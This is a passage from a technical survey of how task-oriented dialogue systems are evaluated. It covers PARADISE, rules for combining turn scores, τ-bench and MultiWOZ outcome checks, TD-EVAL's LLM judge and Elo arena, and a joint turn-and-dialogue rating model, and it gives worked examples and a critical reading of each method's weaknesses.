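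where $c_1, \dots, c_n$ are the costs, and $\alpha$ and $w_1, \dots, w_n$ are weights. The function $z(x) = (x - \bar{x})/\sigma_x$ subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, so that kappa, seconds and utterances are all on one scale. Users fill in a questionnaire after their dialogues, and linear regression finds the weights that best predict their satisfaction. Once the weights are known, the formula can score new dialogues without a questionnaire.

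Walker and colleagues illustrate the method with invented data on two train timetable agents, each with eight users. Agent A asks the user to confirm each detail. Agent B mentions what it has understood in its next question and leaves the user to object. A is more successful, with an average kappa of 0.83 against 0.66, but its dialogues contain 27 repair utterances on average, against about 10 for B. The regression gives

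$$\text{performance} = 0.40\,z(\kappa) - 0.78\,z(\text{repairs})$$

The total number of utterances is excluded because it correlates at 0.91 with the number of repairs and adds almost nothing. B scores higher, at 0.44 against −0.44, even though it completes the task less well. The difference is not statistically significant with only sixteen users, but the example shows how the method settles a trade-off that would otherwise depend on the evaluator's taste.

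PARADISE also scores repaired and unrepaired faults differently. If the system mishears "Torino" and the user corrects it, the extra utterances lower the dialogue's score. If nobody corrects it, kappa also falls. The method would still miss the false promise in P unless the evaluator had put the cancellation terms on the list.

Weights fitted to one set of systems or users may not apply to others. Deriu and colleagues describe a later test on 544 dialogues with three systems, for email, voice dialling and train times. A model fitted to 90% of the dialogues explained about 50% of the variance in satisfaction in the remaining 10%. A model fitted to the email system explained 55% of the variance for the train system and 36% for the dialling system. But a model fitted to novice users explained only 4% of the variance among experienced users of the dialling system. Even the direction of an effect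 can change. PARADISE usually counts length against a dialogue, but in the search dialogues of Chu and colleagues, satisfactory conversations were longer, with 3.15 replies on average against 2.62 for the others.

Walker and colleagues warned against applying the weights to other tasks without testing them. They also proposed using the formula to score parts of a dialogue, such as the stretch in which the agent corrects the departure city. This assumes that whatever makes users like a whole dialogue also makes a part of it good, and they said this assumption needed testing too.

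Regression can also be used to predict a dialogue score from turn scores. Bodigutla and colleagues predicted users' dialogue ratings from the average estimated turn rating, along with features of the last turn and of the whole session. A later model from the same group learns a weight for each turn.

### Rules that need no training

A developer with no dialogue ratings to learn from has to choose a fixed rule. The table gives several such rules for a dialogue with turn scores $s_1, \dots, s_T$, along with their results for P (5, 5, 5, 1, 5) and Q (5, 4, 4, 4, 4). The last column shows their results for hypothetical scores of 2, 5, 5 and 5 on the four replies in the conversation about the Giants, where the assistant first reports on the wrong team.

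| Rule | Formula | P | Q | Giants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{T}\sum s_i$ | 4.20 | 4.20 | 4.25 |
| Minimum | $\min s_i$ | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Last turn | $s_T$ | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Rising weights | $\sum i\,s_i \,/ \sum i$ | 3.93 | 4.07 | 4.70 |
| Share of good turns | share of turns with $s_i \geq 4$ | 80% | 100% | 75% |
| Peak-end | $(\min s_i + s_T)/2$ | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Lower of mean and last turn | $\min(\text{mean}, s_T)$ | 4.20 | 4.00 | 4.25 |

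Averaging lets good replies make up for bad ones, however bad they are. It also makes a severe fault count for less as the conversation gets longer. The 1 in P lowers the average by 0.8. In a twenty-turn dialogue with otherwise perfect scores, it would lower the average by only 0.2, even though the customer would be just as upset to learn that the hotel will not refund the booking.

If the dialogue score is the lowest turn score, later good replies can't make up for a bad one. This suits faults such as false promises and leaked data, which do harm whatever happens next. It is harsh on the Giants conversation, where the user could correct the problem with one short sentence. Long dialogues also have more chances to contain a low score, and a single careless rating can decide the result.

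Using only the last turn's score assumes that the system has repaired any earlier fault by the end. This holds for the Giants conversation but not for P, whose user leaves happy because they don't yet know about the cancellation terms. The last reply may also be easy, such as a goodbye. Taking the lower of the mean and the last-turn score accounts for a bad ending but doesn't solve the problem with P.

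The share of good turns ignores how bad a poor reply is, since a 1 and a 3 both fall below the threshold. It also depends heavily on the evaluator's threshold. If only a 5 counts as good, P stays at 80% but Q falls to 20%.

Rising weights multiply each score by its position, so the fifth turn counts five times as much as the first. They produce the order most people would probably want, with the Giants conversation first and P last. But P comes last only because its false promise comes late. If the agent had made the promise at turn 2, the scores would be 5, 1, 5, 5, 5 and P would get 4.47, well above Q, though the customer would be no better off.

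The same five scores could also describe a misunderstanding at turn 2 that the agent cleared up at turn 3. No formula based only on turn scores can distinguish these two dialogues, because the scores do not show whether anyone repaired the fault. A rater could supply that information by marking each low score as corrected or uncorrected, much as PARADISE distinguishes between the two kinds of misunderstanding.

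### SKG-Eval: recent level plus trend

Shil and Samui, who published SKG-Eval in May 2026, consider a plain average too strict with dialogues that improve and too lenient with dialogues that get worse. Their method scores each reply from 0 to 1 by comparing it with a graph of what the system has said so far. It then combines the recent level of quality with its trend.

For turn scores $u_1, \dots, u_T$ between 0 and 1, the level is a weighted average in which each turn counts about 10% more than the one before:

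$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{T} w_i u_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{0.1(i-1)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{T} e^{0.1(j-1)}}$$

The trend $\hat\beta$ is the slope of the straight line that best fits the scores, again with these weights. It is the average change in quality per turn. The dialogue score is

$$S = L + 5 \cdot \frac{T}{20} \cdot \hat\beta$$

with any result below 0 or above 1 moved to the nearest limit. The factor $T/20$ makes the adjustment grow with length, because the same slope adds up to a larger change over a longer conversation. The adjustment works out at a quarter of the slope times the number of turns.

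Applying the formula to the hotel dialogues requires converting the ratings to the 0-to-1 scale, where a 5 becomes 1, a 4 becomes 0.75 and a 1 becomes 0. With five turns, the multiplier is 1.25.

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaled turn scores | 1, 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 |
| Level | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Slope per turn | −0.089 | −0.045 |
| Adjustment for trend | −0.11 | −0.06 |
| Dialogue score | 0.67 | 0.73 |

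Q scores higher, mostly because of the trend. But the trend is a strange thing to measure here, since P has one terrible reply near the end rather than a steady decline, and Q loses points only because its first reply was better than the rest. The position of a fault affects the score even more than it does with rising weights. Moving P's false promise to turn 2 raises its score from 0.67 to 0.96. Moving it to turn 1 raises the score to the maximum of 1, the same as for a flawless dialogue, because the formula counts the later replies as a strong improvement.

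These problems are most severe in short dialogues, where a single score can tilt the line. In a conversation of thirty turns that slowly goes wrong, a slope is a sensible thing to look at. (The example also borrows only the formula. SKG-Eval's own turn scores check a reply against earlier statements, not against outside facts, so the false promise would probably not get a low score in the first place.)

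Shil and Samui tested the dialogue scores against human ratings on MultiChallenge, a set of long and difficult conversations. Three annotators rated a random sample, whose size the paper does not give, and their agreement was a kappa of 0.71. SKG-Eval's rank correlation with their ratings was 0.74, compared with 0.61 for a GPT-4o judge that saw the whole conversation. Replacing the recency weights with a uniform average lowered SKG-Eval's correlation to 0.70, and using a multiplier of 5 at every length lowered it to 0.72.

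The aggregation formula therefore helps a little, but SKG-Eval keeps most of its lead over the GPT-4o judge without the recency weights. The turn scores seem to matter more, since replacing SKG-Eval's way of detecting contradictions with a standard language model classifier reduced performance by 0.09, about twice as much as removing the recency weights. The experiment did not test taking the minimum turn score or the last turn's score, so it doesn't show whether the formula beats those simpler rules.

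### Fixed rules against a trained model

Komma and colleagues compared several simple rules for combining turn scores, using conversations with Alexa. Experts rated each turn from 1 to 5, then the whole dialogue on the same scale, and also recorded whether the user had reached their goals. The main dataset has 3,569 dialogues from ten services. About a fifth of the dialogues had two raters, who came within one point of each other 79% to 86% of the time in weekly checks. The dialogue ratings had a rank correlation of 0.86 with goal completion, but only 0.45 with the user's apparent sentiment.

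A dialogue counted as poor if its rating was 3 or lower. Each rule predicted which dialogues were poor from the automatic defect probabilities described earlier, with the same threshold of 0.5. The union rule flagged a dialogue if either the mean probability or the last turn's probability was at least 0.5. This is equivalent to taking the lower of the two scores when higher scores are better.

The competitor was a model trained on 2,855 of the dialogues and their expert ratings. It takes a numerical summary of each turn from the same defect detector, keeps the highest value of each number across the turns, and adds counts of the words in the dialogue. A random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, then classifies the dialogue as poor or not. The table gives results on the 714 test dialogues and on the 105 from the shopping service, which was not in the training data. Precision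 is the share of flagged dialogues that were poor, recall is the share of poor dialogues that the method flagged, and F1 combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$.

| Method | Ten services: precision | Recall | F1 | Shopping: precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | .84 | .54 | .66 | .39 | .77 | .52 |
| Last turn | .83 | .68 | .75 | .47 | .23 | .31 |
| Rising weights | .83 | .63 | .72 | .41 | .67 | .51 |
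| Union of mean and last turn | .82 | .73 | .77 | .38 | .77 | .51 |
| Trained model | .78 | .83 | .81 | .48 | .80 | .60 |

On the ten services, every rule that favours the end of the dialogue beats the mean, which fits the evidence for recency in task-oriented dialogues. But these dialogues average only 2.62 turns, so the last turn makes up more than a third of a typical one. On the new shopping service, where conversations average 4.78 turns, the last turn alone identifies fewer than a quarter of the poor dialogues, so its F1 of .75 on the ten services would have badly misled an evaluator who relied on it.

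The trained model has the highest F1 in both cases, leading the union by four points on the ten services and nine in shopping. All the methods do much worse in shopping, where more than half of the dialogues the model flags are good. Some of the model's lead may come from the fixed threshold. The simple rules all have high precision and lower recall on the ten services, which suggests that a threshold below 0.5 would have worked better for them. Komma and colleagues found that the best threshold varied between services, but they kept one value so that the rules would work anywhere without tuning.

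The area under the ROC curve, which does not depend on the threshold, gives similar results. It is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen poor dialogue as worse than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Length of dialogue | Number of dialogues | Union of mean and last turn | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 turns | 535 | .76 | .79 |
| 4 to 6 turns | 149 | .73 | .80 |
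| 7 turns or more | 30 | .69 | .84 |

The gap widens from 3 points in short dialogues to 15 in long ones. The 15-point figure comes from only 30 dialogues and could easily be off by several points, but the middle group shows the same trend. Simple rules plausibly do worse in longer conversations because good and bad turns can combine in more ways. The comparison doesn't show that better weights explain the model's success, because the model also has access to the words of the dialogue, while the rules use only one number per turn.

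Komma and colleagues use three made-up dialogues to show where the methods go wrong. In the first, a user asks where their package is and gets a good answer. The user then asks what is in it, and the assistant says it is having trouble accessing the information. Finally, the user asks for a notification, and the assistant says when the package will arrive. The researchers call the second reply a fatal turn, meaning one that makes the whole dialogue defective. In the second dialogue, the user has to ask three times when a delivery will come before getting an answer. In the third, the user asks the price of milk and then the price of organic milk, and gets both.

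The table shows the estimated probability that each turn is defective, so here high numbers are bad. The original comparison did not include the worst-turn column, which corresponds to the minimum rule.

| Dialogue | Each turn | Mean | Last turn | Worst turn | Likely human verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal turn | .05, .75, .01 | .27 | .01 | .75 | Poor |
| Repeated request | .99, .99, .02 | .67 | .02 | .99 | Poor |
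| Refined request | .90, .20 | .55 | .20 | .90 | Good |

At a threshold of 0.5, the mean correctly classifies only the dialogue with the repeated request, and the last turn correctly classifies only the one with the refined request. The union also misses the fatal turn, because neither of its parts reaches 0.5. Komma and colleagues report that the trained model is better at finding fatal turns early or in the middle of a dialogue, where the false promise in P would be.

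Both the mean and the trained model score the milk dialogue wrongly, with the trained model giving it .63. The error comes from the turn scores. When a user asks a second, similar question, the defect detector tends to treat it as a sign that the first answer failed, but this user was just curious about another product. The worst-turn rule is also wrong here, but it is the only simple rule in the table that catches the fatal turn. A developer worried about such turns could report the worst turn next to the average, and read the flagged turn before concluding that the dialogue was poor.

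## How does TD-EVAL combine turn scores with comparisons of whole dialogues?

All the rules above calculate a dialogue score from turn scores. TD-EVAL evaluates turns and whole dialogues separately. Acikgoz and colleagues at the University of Illinois published this method for task-oriented systems in 2025, in response to the outcome checks of MultiWOZ and τ-bench, which can pass a dialogue that contains a serious fault. An LLM judge first rates every reply on three scales, then reads two whole dialogues from competing systems and picks the better one.

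### How MultiWOZ and τ-bench check outcomes

MultiWOZ is a collection of written conversations in which people look for restaurants, hotels, trains, taxis and attractions in and around Cambridge. It has two outcome checks, Inform and Success. A dialogue passes Inform if the system offered something that meets the user's constraints, such as an expensive restaurant in the centre. It passes Success if the system also supplied everything the user requested. If the system suggests a suitable restaurant but never confirms the table the user asked for, the dialogue fails Success. Each check gives a 0 or a 1, and researchers report the percentage of dialogues that pass.

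Evaluators traditionally replace names, addresses and similar details in the replies with placeholders before running these checks. The text then shows that the system gave a hotel's name, but not whether the name was correct.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025), in *τ-BENCH*, describe a stricter check. τ-bench has 115 tasks for its online shop and 50 for its airline. The agent can look up and change records through software tools, and it has to follow a written policy. The score for a dialogue, called the reward, is

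$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

where $r_{\text{action}}$ is 1 if the database at the end is identical to the expected one, and $r_{\text{output}}$ is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required information. Otherwise each is 0, so the agent has to get both right.

In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only one of these is possible, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. The agent passes if its only change to the database is the return of the bottle and its messages contain the strings "54.04" and "41.64". How it reaches that result during the conversation doesn't affect whether it passes.

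The check works only if each task has one correct outcome. Yao and colleagues therefore tested each customer's instructions on an agent, rewrote whatever was ambiguous, and repeated this until they were satisfied. For the shop, they ran more than 40 trials of each task and inspected the tasks that agents rarely or never passed. The simulated customer can still make a mistake that causes the agent to fail, but this seems rare. They tried four ways of simulating the customer, read 50 failed airline dialogues for each, and attributed at most 4% of the failures to the customer.

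An agent may pass a task once and fail it the next time, because the customer's wording varies. τ-bench therefore also reports $\text{pass}^k$, the chance that an agent passes the same task in all of $k$ attempts (the $k$ is a label here, not an exponent). If an agent passes $c$ out of $n$ trials of a task, the estimate for that task is

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

and the benchmark averages this over the tasks. For an agent that passes 6 trials out of 8, the estimate is 75% for one attempt, 54% for two and 21% for four. GPT-4o, the best model in the original tests, passed 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt but fewer than 25% on all of eight.

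Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can earn a reward of 1 while breaking the policy, for example by processing a return without first asking the customer to confirm it. When they withheld the policy from the agent, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks, but only from 61.2% to 56.8% on the shop tasks. The shop's rules are close to common sense, so the agent may often have followed them without reading them. But it could also have broken rules that don't affect the reward, like the one about confirmation.

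To find out why agents fail, Yao and colleagues read 40 shop dialogues in which GPT-4o received a reward of 0. Four of the failures came from errors in the customer's instructions. In more than half of the other 36, the agent entered a wrong detail into a tool or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. In a quarter, it took the wrong kind of action, usually because it misunderstood a rule, and in the rest it dealt with only part of the request.

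### The invented restaurant and the miscounted T-shirts

Acikgoz and colleagues give one example from each benchmark of a fault that the outcome check missed. In the MultiWOZ dialogue, the user wants an expensive restaurant in the centre that serves Caribbean food or, failing that, European food. The database search for Caribbean food finds nothing, but the agent says it has found a restaurant and offers to book a table. The user then asks about European food, and the agent correctly reports three matches. The dialogue scores 100% on both Inform and Success. The later search satisfies both checks despite the earlier false statement, and the placeholder for the restaurant's name hides that there was no restaurant to name.

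The user has no reason to ask about European food after hearing that a Caribbean restaurant is available. The user's messages may have come from a recorded conversation in which the original system answered correctly. A real customer would more likely have accepted the table, and an outcome check could plausibly have detected the resulting error. The example may therefore overstate how easily such a fault escapes notice in live use.

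In the τ-bench example, a customer asks how many T-shirt options the shop has. The right answer is 10, but the agent says 12 and then lists the options by number. The dialogue still gets a reward of 1, because τ-bench only checks whether the right string appears somewhere in the agent's messages. The match probably came from the number of the tenth item on the list.

TD-EVAL's judge gave the restaurant reply an average of 1.33 out of 5 and the T-shirt reply an average of 3.00. The second score seems generous for a wrong answer to a simple question, and a developer who read only the replies that scored 2 or less would miss it. The judge's explanations contradict each other. One mentions 10 T-shirts and 2 that are unavailable, which suggests that the agent had counted out-of-stock items. Another states that the database lists 11. The judge marked the number as wrong but failed to count the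 T-shirts correctly itself.

### Three scores for each reply

The judge receives the conversation so far and the database result. It rates each reply from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good) on three scales, with a separate prompt for each.

| Scale | What the judge considers | Restaurant reply | T-shirt reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation cohesion | Whether the reply is relevant, stays on topic and follows logically from the conversation | 2 | 4 |
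| Backend knowledge consistency | Whether the reply reflects the database result accurately and makes sensible use of it | 1 | 2 |
| Policy compliance | Whether the agent asks for the details it needs, offers a suitable number of suggestions, avoids acting too early and follows the prescribed steps | 1 | 3 |
| Average | | 1.33 | 3.00 |

The policy prompt depends on the service. The one for restaurants lists details that may matter, such as the booking time and the number of people, and gives two rules. If the search returns only the number of matches, the agent should report that number and ask for more details if it needs to narrow the search. If the search returns the matches themselves, the agent should present them unless something vital is still missing. A developer with a different service would have to write a different policy, and the quality of that policy limits the quality of the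 score.

The judge must give its score first and then justify it in at most two sentences. Because language models generate text from beginning to end, the score is already fixed when the judge writes its justification. The justification can still help a developer find the fault, but it isn't a reliable record of how the judge chose the score.

The three scales overlap more than their names suggest. All three prompts include the database result, and the judge marked the restaurant reply down for cohesion because the database contained no such restaurant, then gave much the same reason on the other two scales. One false statement therefore counted three times in the average, whereas an accurate reply that asked for a detail too late might lose points only for policy compliance.

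Also, the judge can check a reply only against the information it receives, so it could detect the false promise in dialogue P only if the database result or the policy included the hotel's terms.

Acikgoz and colleagues average these scores to compare models, which creates the same problem that dialogue P illustrates. The restaurant dialogue, as printed, has four replies. If the other three had scored 5 on every scale, the dialogue would average 4.08. The best model in their tests averaged 4.49 overall, so a dialogue with an invented restaurant would hardly stand out. The individual scores are much more useful than the average for finding faults.

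### Comparing whole dialogues in the arena

Acikgoz and colleagues give a different reason for adding a second step. If one agent averages 4.2 per turn and another 4.0, the difference doesn't show which was better at meeting users' goals or recovering from mistakes. They therefore set up the TOD (task-oriented dialogue) Agent Arena, in which two models each hold a conversation about the same task. The judge reads both conversations and decides whether the first was better, the second was better, or they were roughly equal.

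The published prompt for this step does not quite match its purpose. It repeats the criteria from the three turn-level scales almost word for word, then has the judge choose the better conversation overall. None of the criteria covers whether the agent completed the user's task or recovered from a mistake. The prompt includes the two conversations but not the user's goal, so the judge has to infer the goal from what the user says. The judge may well consider task completion and recovery from mistakes anyway, but nobody can check because it gives no justification in this step.

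The arena turns these verdicts into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. Every model starts at 1000. Before each match, the ratings of models $A$ and $B$ give an expected score for $A$:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

After the match, the rating changes in proportion to the difference between the actual score and the expected one:

$$R_A' = R_A + K\,(S_A - E_A)$$

Here $S_A$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and $K$ is a constant that sets how far one match can move a rating. Model $B$'s rating changes by the same amount as $A$'s in the opposite direction. These are the standard formulas. Acikgoz and colleagues describe the procedure in words and give the starting value of 1000, but not the formulas or the value of $K$.

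Suppose $A$ has a rating of 1100, $B$ has a rating of 1000, and $K$ is 32, a common choice in chess. The expected score for $A$ is then 0.64.

| Verdict | Change for A | New rating of A | New rating of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's dialogue is better | +11.5 | 1111.5 | 988.5 |
| Equal | −4.5 | 1095.5 | 1004.5 |
| B's dialogue is better | −20.5 | 1079.5 | 1020.5 |

$A$ gains little from beating a weaker rival and loses almost twice as much if the rival wins. It even loses a few points for a tie, because its higher rating implied a better result.

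The order of the matches also matters when ratings are updated after each one. If two models start at 1000 and each beats the other once, the later winner ends up about 3 points ahead, because it beat a rival whose rating had just gone up. Small differences in Elo are therefore not meaningful unless the researchers have averaged over many orders or used a method that calculates ratings from all the matches at once.

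An Elo rating scores a system as a whole, so it doesn't identify the dialogues that went badly. It is also relative to the other models in the arena, so a model with a high rating could still be bad at the job if its rivals are worse. Agents can also be ranked by something other than pairwise verdicts. Arena, a company known for leaderboards based on users' pairwise votes, ranks agents with a method that treats each one as a system of several components.

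### Two rankings that stay separate

TD-EVAL reports both turn scores and dialogue-level Elo ratings but doesn't merge them into one number. Acikgoz and colleagues publish them in separate tables and give no formula for converting between them. Keeping them separate avoids the arbitrary weights of an aggregation rule, but if one system has better turn scores and another wins more comparisons, the developer has to decide which matters more.

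Acikgoz and colleagues tested nine models, all from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are dated. The turn-level and dialogue-level results partly agree. On the turn scales, OpenAI's o1 came first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet second and Llama 3.1 405B third. In the arena, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was far ahead, with 571 wins in 600 matches. GPT-3.5 Turbo came last in the arena and also had low turn scores.

Seven models appear in both tables, and the rank correlation between their turn scores and their Elo ratings is about 0.68. The two rankings are similar, but with only seven models the correlation would have to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of judging single turns rather than whole dialogues, because the judge rated the replies on a scale but compared the dialogues in pairs. That difference alone could change the order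 of the models.

The arena results are also inconsistent. The text of the paper's July 2025 version gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet a rating of 1514 and puts Mistral Large second with 1069, but the table in the same version gives Claude 1280 and puts a different model second. The project's web page also lists 1280 for Claude.

The model won 95% of its matches, which fits the higher rating better. Since the ratings always average 1000, a model rated 1514 is almost 600 points above its rivals' average, and the Elo formula predicts that it would win about 97% of its matches. A model rated 1280 is a little over 300 points above its rivals' average and should win about 87%. However, a small $K$ would keep the ratings closer to 1000 after the same number of matches, so both sets of ratings could come from the same verdicts with different settings. They could also come from two separate runs.

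The change in second place is not very surprising, because a few different verdicts could reverse the order of Mistral Large and GPT-4o. In the text, Mistral Large is only 13 points ahead, so it would be expected to win about 52% of matches between them.

This matters because Mistral Large reached its position without having some of the best turn scores, and Acikgoz and colleagues infer from this that it recovers well from its mistakes and is more pleasant to deal with over a whole conversation. They may be right, and a dialogue-level comparison should reveal such qualities. But they didn't test the inference, for example by counting how often each model corrected an earlier error. The judge could have preferred Mistral Large's dialogues for some other reason, such as their length or style.

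### Agreement with human ratings

Acikgoz and colleagues also compared TD-EVAL with the judgements of ten PhD students in language technology, whom they recruited through their own networks. The lopsided ratings mentioned earlier, nearly 90% of which were 4 or 5, come from a first stage that measured how well the annotators agreed. The main comparison used 90 dialogues with 490 turns in total. The annotators rated replies on the same three scales as the judge, and rated each whole dialogue for task completion and coherence.

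A mistake in the written instructions may have added some noise to the ratings. They define 1 as the worst rating and 5 as the best, but the description of each scale lists "Very Good" as number 1 and "Very Bad" as number 5. Most annotators must have understood the intended order, or the ratings would not have been so high, but a few could still have reversed some ratings.

The table shows how well several automatic methods agreed with the human ratings. LMUnit is a model that scores text against plain-language questions, such as whether a reply reflects the database accurately. Randolph's kappa is another chance-corrected coefficient of agreement, which assumes that people rating at random would use every label equally often.

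| What the method scored | Method | AC1 | Randolph's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single replies, both benchmarks | LMUnit | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| | TD-EVAL | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Whole dialogues, MultiWOZ | Success, with placeholders | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| | Success, with the original text | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| | LMUnit | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| | TD-EVAL | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Whole dialogues, τ-bench | Reward | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| | LMUnit | 0.34 | 0.30 |
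| | TD-EVAL | 0.47 | 0.42 |

Across both benchmarks, TD-EVAL's AC1 for whole dialogues was 0.57, against 0.41 for the outcome checks. Most of this advantage comes from MultiWOZ. On τ-bench, TD-EVAL leads the reward by only 0.04. A small lead makes sense there, as τ-bench compares the whole database with the expected result and has fewer obvious weaknesses than Inform and Success. The lead could easily be due to chance, because even if all 90 dialogues had come from τ-bench, a percentage based on them would have a standard error of about 5 points.

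An AC1 of 0.56 for single replies is less impressive than it may sound. With five possible grades, a Randolph's kappa of 0.50 means that the judge and the human gave exactly the same grade about 60% of the time. If the ratings in the main comparison were as lopsided as those in the first stage, then one grade, either 4 or 5, made up at least about 45% of them. A program that gave every reply that grade would have matched the annotators at least that often. As in the invented example of 100 replies, the overall figure could also be this high despite poor agreement on the few bad ones.

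Some of the gap between TD-EVAL and the outcome checks may come from converting the scores. A yes/no result and a rating from 1 to 5 can be compared only after one is converted, and the agreement coefficients depend on the number of labels. A Randolph's kappa of 0.42, for example, corresponds to 54% raw agreement with five labels and 71% with two. The annotators considered both task completion and coherence, while the outcome checks and LMUnit's dialogue-level question covered only task completion, so neither can be expected to match the annotators' ratings.

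It is also unclear which part of TD-EVAL the figure of 0.57 describes. The annotators rated each dialogue individually, but the arena produces only verdicts on pairs of dialogues, which cannot be compared directly with those ratings. TD-EVAL must therefore have scored each dialogue in some other way, perhaps by averaging its turn scores or by using an additional prompt to have the judge rate the whole dialogue. Acikgoz and colleagues do not say which method they used.

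TD-EVAL also does not report a test of the arena's verdicts against human preferences. The annotators could easily have provided one by reading pairs of dialogues and picking the better one, as the judge does. The human study therefore supports the turn-level scores and some unspecified dialogue-level score, but provides little evidence about the Elo ratings. The inference about Mistral Large's ability to recover is even weaker, because it depends on a difference between the arena and the turn scores.

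### GPT-4o as judge, user and contestant

In the main experiments, GPT-4o judged the replies and dialogues, played the user on both benchmarks, and was one of the models being tested. This is a concern because LLM judges can favour text from their own model. The results don't show an obvious bias, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4o at both levels. But a moderate bias could still have moved GPT-4o up by a place or two, since as little as 13 points separated one place from the next in the arena.

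Acikgoz and colleagues ran two tests of the judge. In the first, GPT-4o scored the same τ-bench replies from three agents five times, and the scores hardly changed. This shows that the judge is consistent, which helps developers compare two versions of a system. It doesn't rule out favouritism, because a biased judge could give the same biased score every time.

The second test is more relevant. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each judged replies from GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The three judges gave similar scores, although Llama's were sometimes higher, and all ranked the agents in the same order. If GPT-4o strongly favoured its own replies, the other judges should have ranked it lower than it ranked itself. However, three agents have only six possible orders, and these three differed enough in ability that a small bias would probably not have changed the ranking.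 The test also covered only the turn-level scores and not the arena, where the judge has just three possible answers, so even a slight preference for a familiar style could decide a close match.

Both tests kept GPT-4o as the simulated user. As an agent, GPT-4o may handle messages written by GPT-4o better than those of real customers, who make typing errors, change their minds and leave things out. If so, its scores would be too high whichever model judged it. Researchers could check this by running the same agents with a simulated user based on another model and seeing whether the ranking changes.

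The three turn scales also limit what TD-EVAL can find, whichever model does the judging. *ATOD*, a later benchmark, covers agents that must track several goals at once, remember details over a long period and offer help before the user asks. None of TD-EVAL's scales specifically measures these abilities. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that more varied conversations will need other measures, and recommend using TD-EVAL alongside outcome checks rather than in place of them.

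## What other methods evaluate turns and dialogues together?

TD-EVAL scores turns and dialogues in separate steps and reports the results side by side. Other methods connect the two levels earlier. Some researchers have trained one model on both turn and dialogue ratings, and others have an LLM judge take notes on each turn before it rates the conversation. A dialogue score can also be defined so that it follows exactly from the turn scores. These methods need very different data, and some never produce a turn score that a developer could read.

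### One network for expert and user ratings

Bodigutla and colleagues developed their joint model in 2020 because averaging turn ratings can hide a disastrous turn. In their example, a user orders a cab, hears the price and says "No, cancel my ride". The assistant confirms the booking and charges $50. The three turns are rated 5, 5 and 1, which average 3.7, but the whole dialogue is rated 1.

The training data came from 3,129 dialogues across 28 Alexa domains (services such as music, weather and cab booking), handled by two different systems. Experts rated every turn for Response Quality, and users rated each dialogue from 1 to 5 when it ended. The model works in four steps:

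1. A sentence encoder, which turns text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, processes the user's message and the reply. The model adds up to 15 other facts about the turn, such as whether the user interrupted and how closely their next request resembles this one.
2. A recurrent network reads the turns in both directions and estimates the expert rating of each.
3. An attention mechanism gives each turn a weight, and the model takes the weighted average of its turn estimates.
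4. The model combines this average with the network's numerical summary of the conversation to predict the user's rating.

Training minimises the errors at both levels together:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2\sigma_t^2}\mathcal{L}_t + \frac{1}{2\sigma_d^2}\mathcal{L}_d + \log\sigma_t + \log\sigma_d$$

$\mathcal{L}_t$ and $\mathcal{L}_d$ are the mean squared errors for turns and dialogues. The network learns $\sigma_t$ and $\sigma_d$, which stand for the noise in each kind of rating. A larger $\sigma$ gives the corresponding error less weight, and the logarithms prevent the network from lowering the loss by making both values huge.

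The learned ratio of $\sigma_d^2$ to $\sigma_t^2$ was 1.2, so errors on dialogues counted about 83% as much as errors on turns. Bodigutla and colleagues conclude that the users' ratings vary more than the experts'. But the loss is lowest when each $\sigma^2$ equals the mean squared error on its task, so the ratio would also exceed 1 if users rated consistently but for reasons the model could not detect.

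The table shows the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual user ratings. The 95% margins of error are about 0.06 for both systems together and about 0.10 for system B, which had only 96 test dialogues.

| Model | Uses expert turn ratings | Both systems | System A only | System B only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting (an ensemble of decision trees) | No | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Gradient boosting with the average turn estimate | Yes | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
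| Recurrent network with sentence encoder | No | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Joint model | Yes | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

The joint model reached 0.70, compared with 0.63 for the group's earlier best model, but the margins overlap, and the earlier model did better on system B alone. It is also unclear how much the turn ratings helped. A recurrent network that did not use them reached 0.66, and the same network without the sentence encoder's output reached only 0.48, so much of the improvement may come from better text features.

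The attention weights seem to have little effect. In a published 12-turn dialogue about the film *Hustlers*, the learned weights range from 0.073 for a turn that experts rated 5 to 0.090 for two turns they rated 1, while equal weights would be 0.083. The weighted average of the turn estimates is 2.54, and the plain average is 2.65. Weights in the same proportion would lower the cab dialogue's average only from 3.7 to about 3.5. If the model detects such failures, it probably does so through its summary of the conversation.

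In another published dialogue, an illustration rather than a recording from the live system, the user gave a rating of 4 but the model predicted 2.3. The assistant cannot book the first restaurant, asks for a time and date for the second, and then finds nothing available and suggests no alternative. Bodigutla and colleagues attribute the gap to a generous user and note that the model doesn't account for personal preferences. But the model's turn estimates were also wrong. The assistant stayed silent when the user said "Ok" and "Stop", and experts rated both turns 4, while the model estimated 1.0 and 1.5. The experts' seven turn ratings average 3.6, fairly close to the user's 4.

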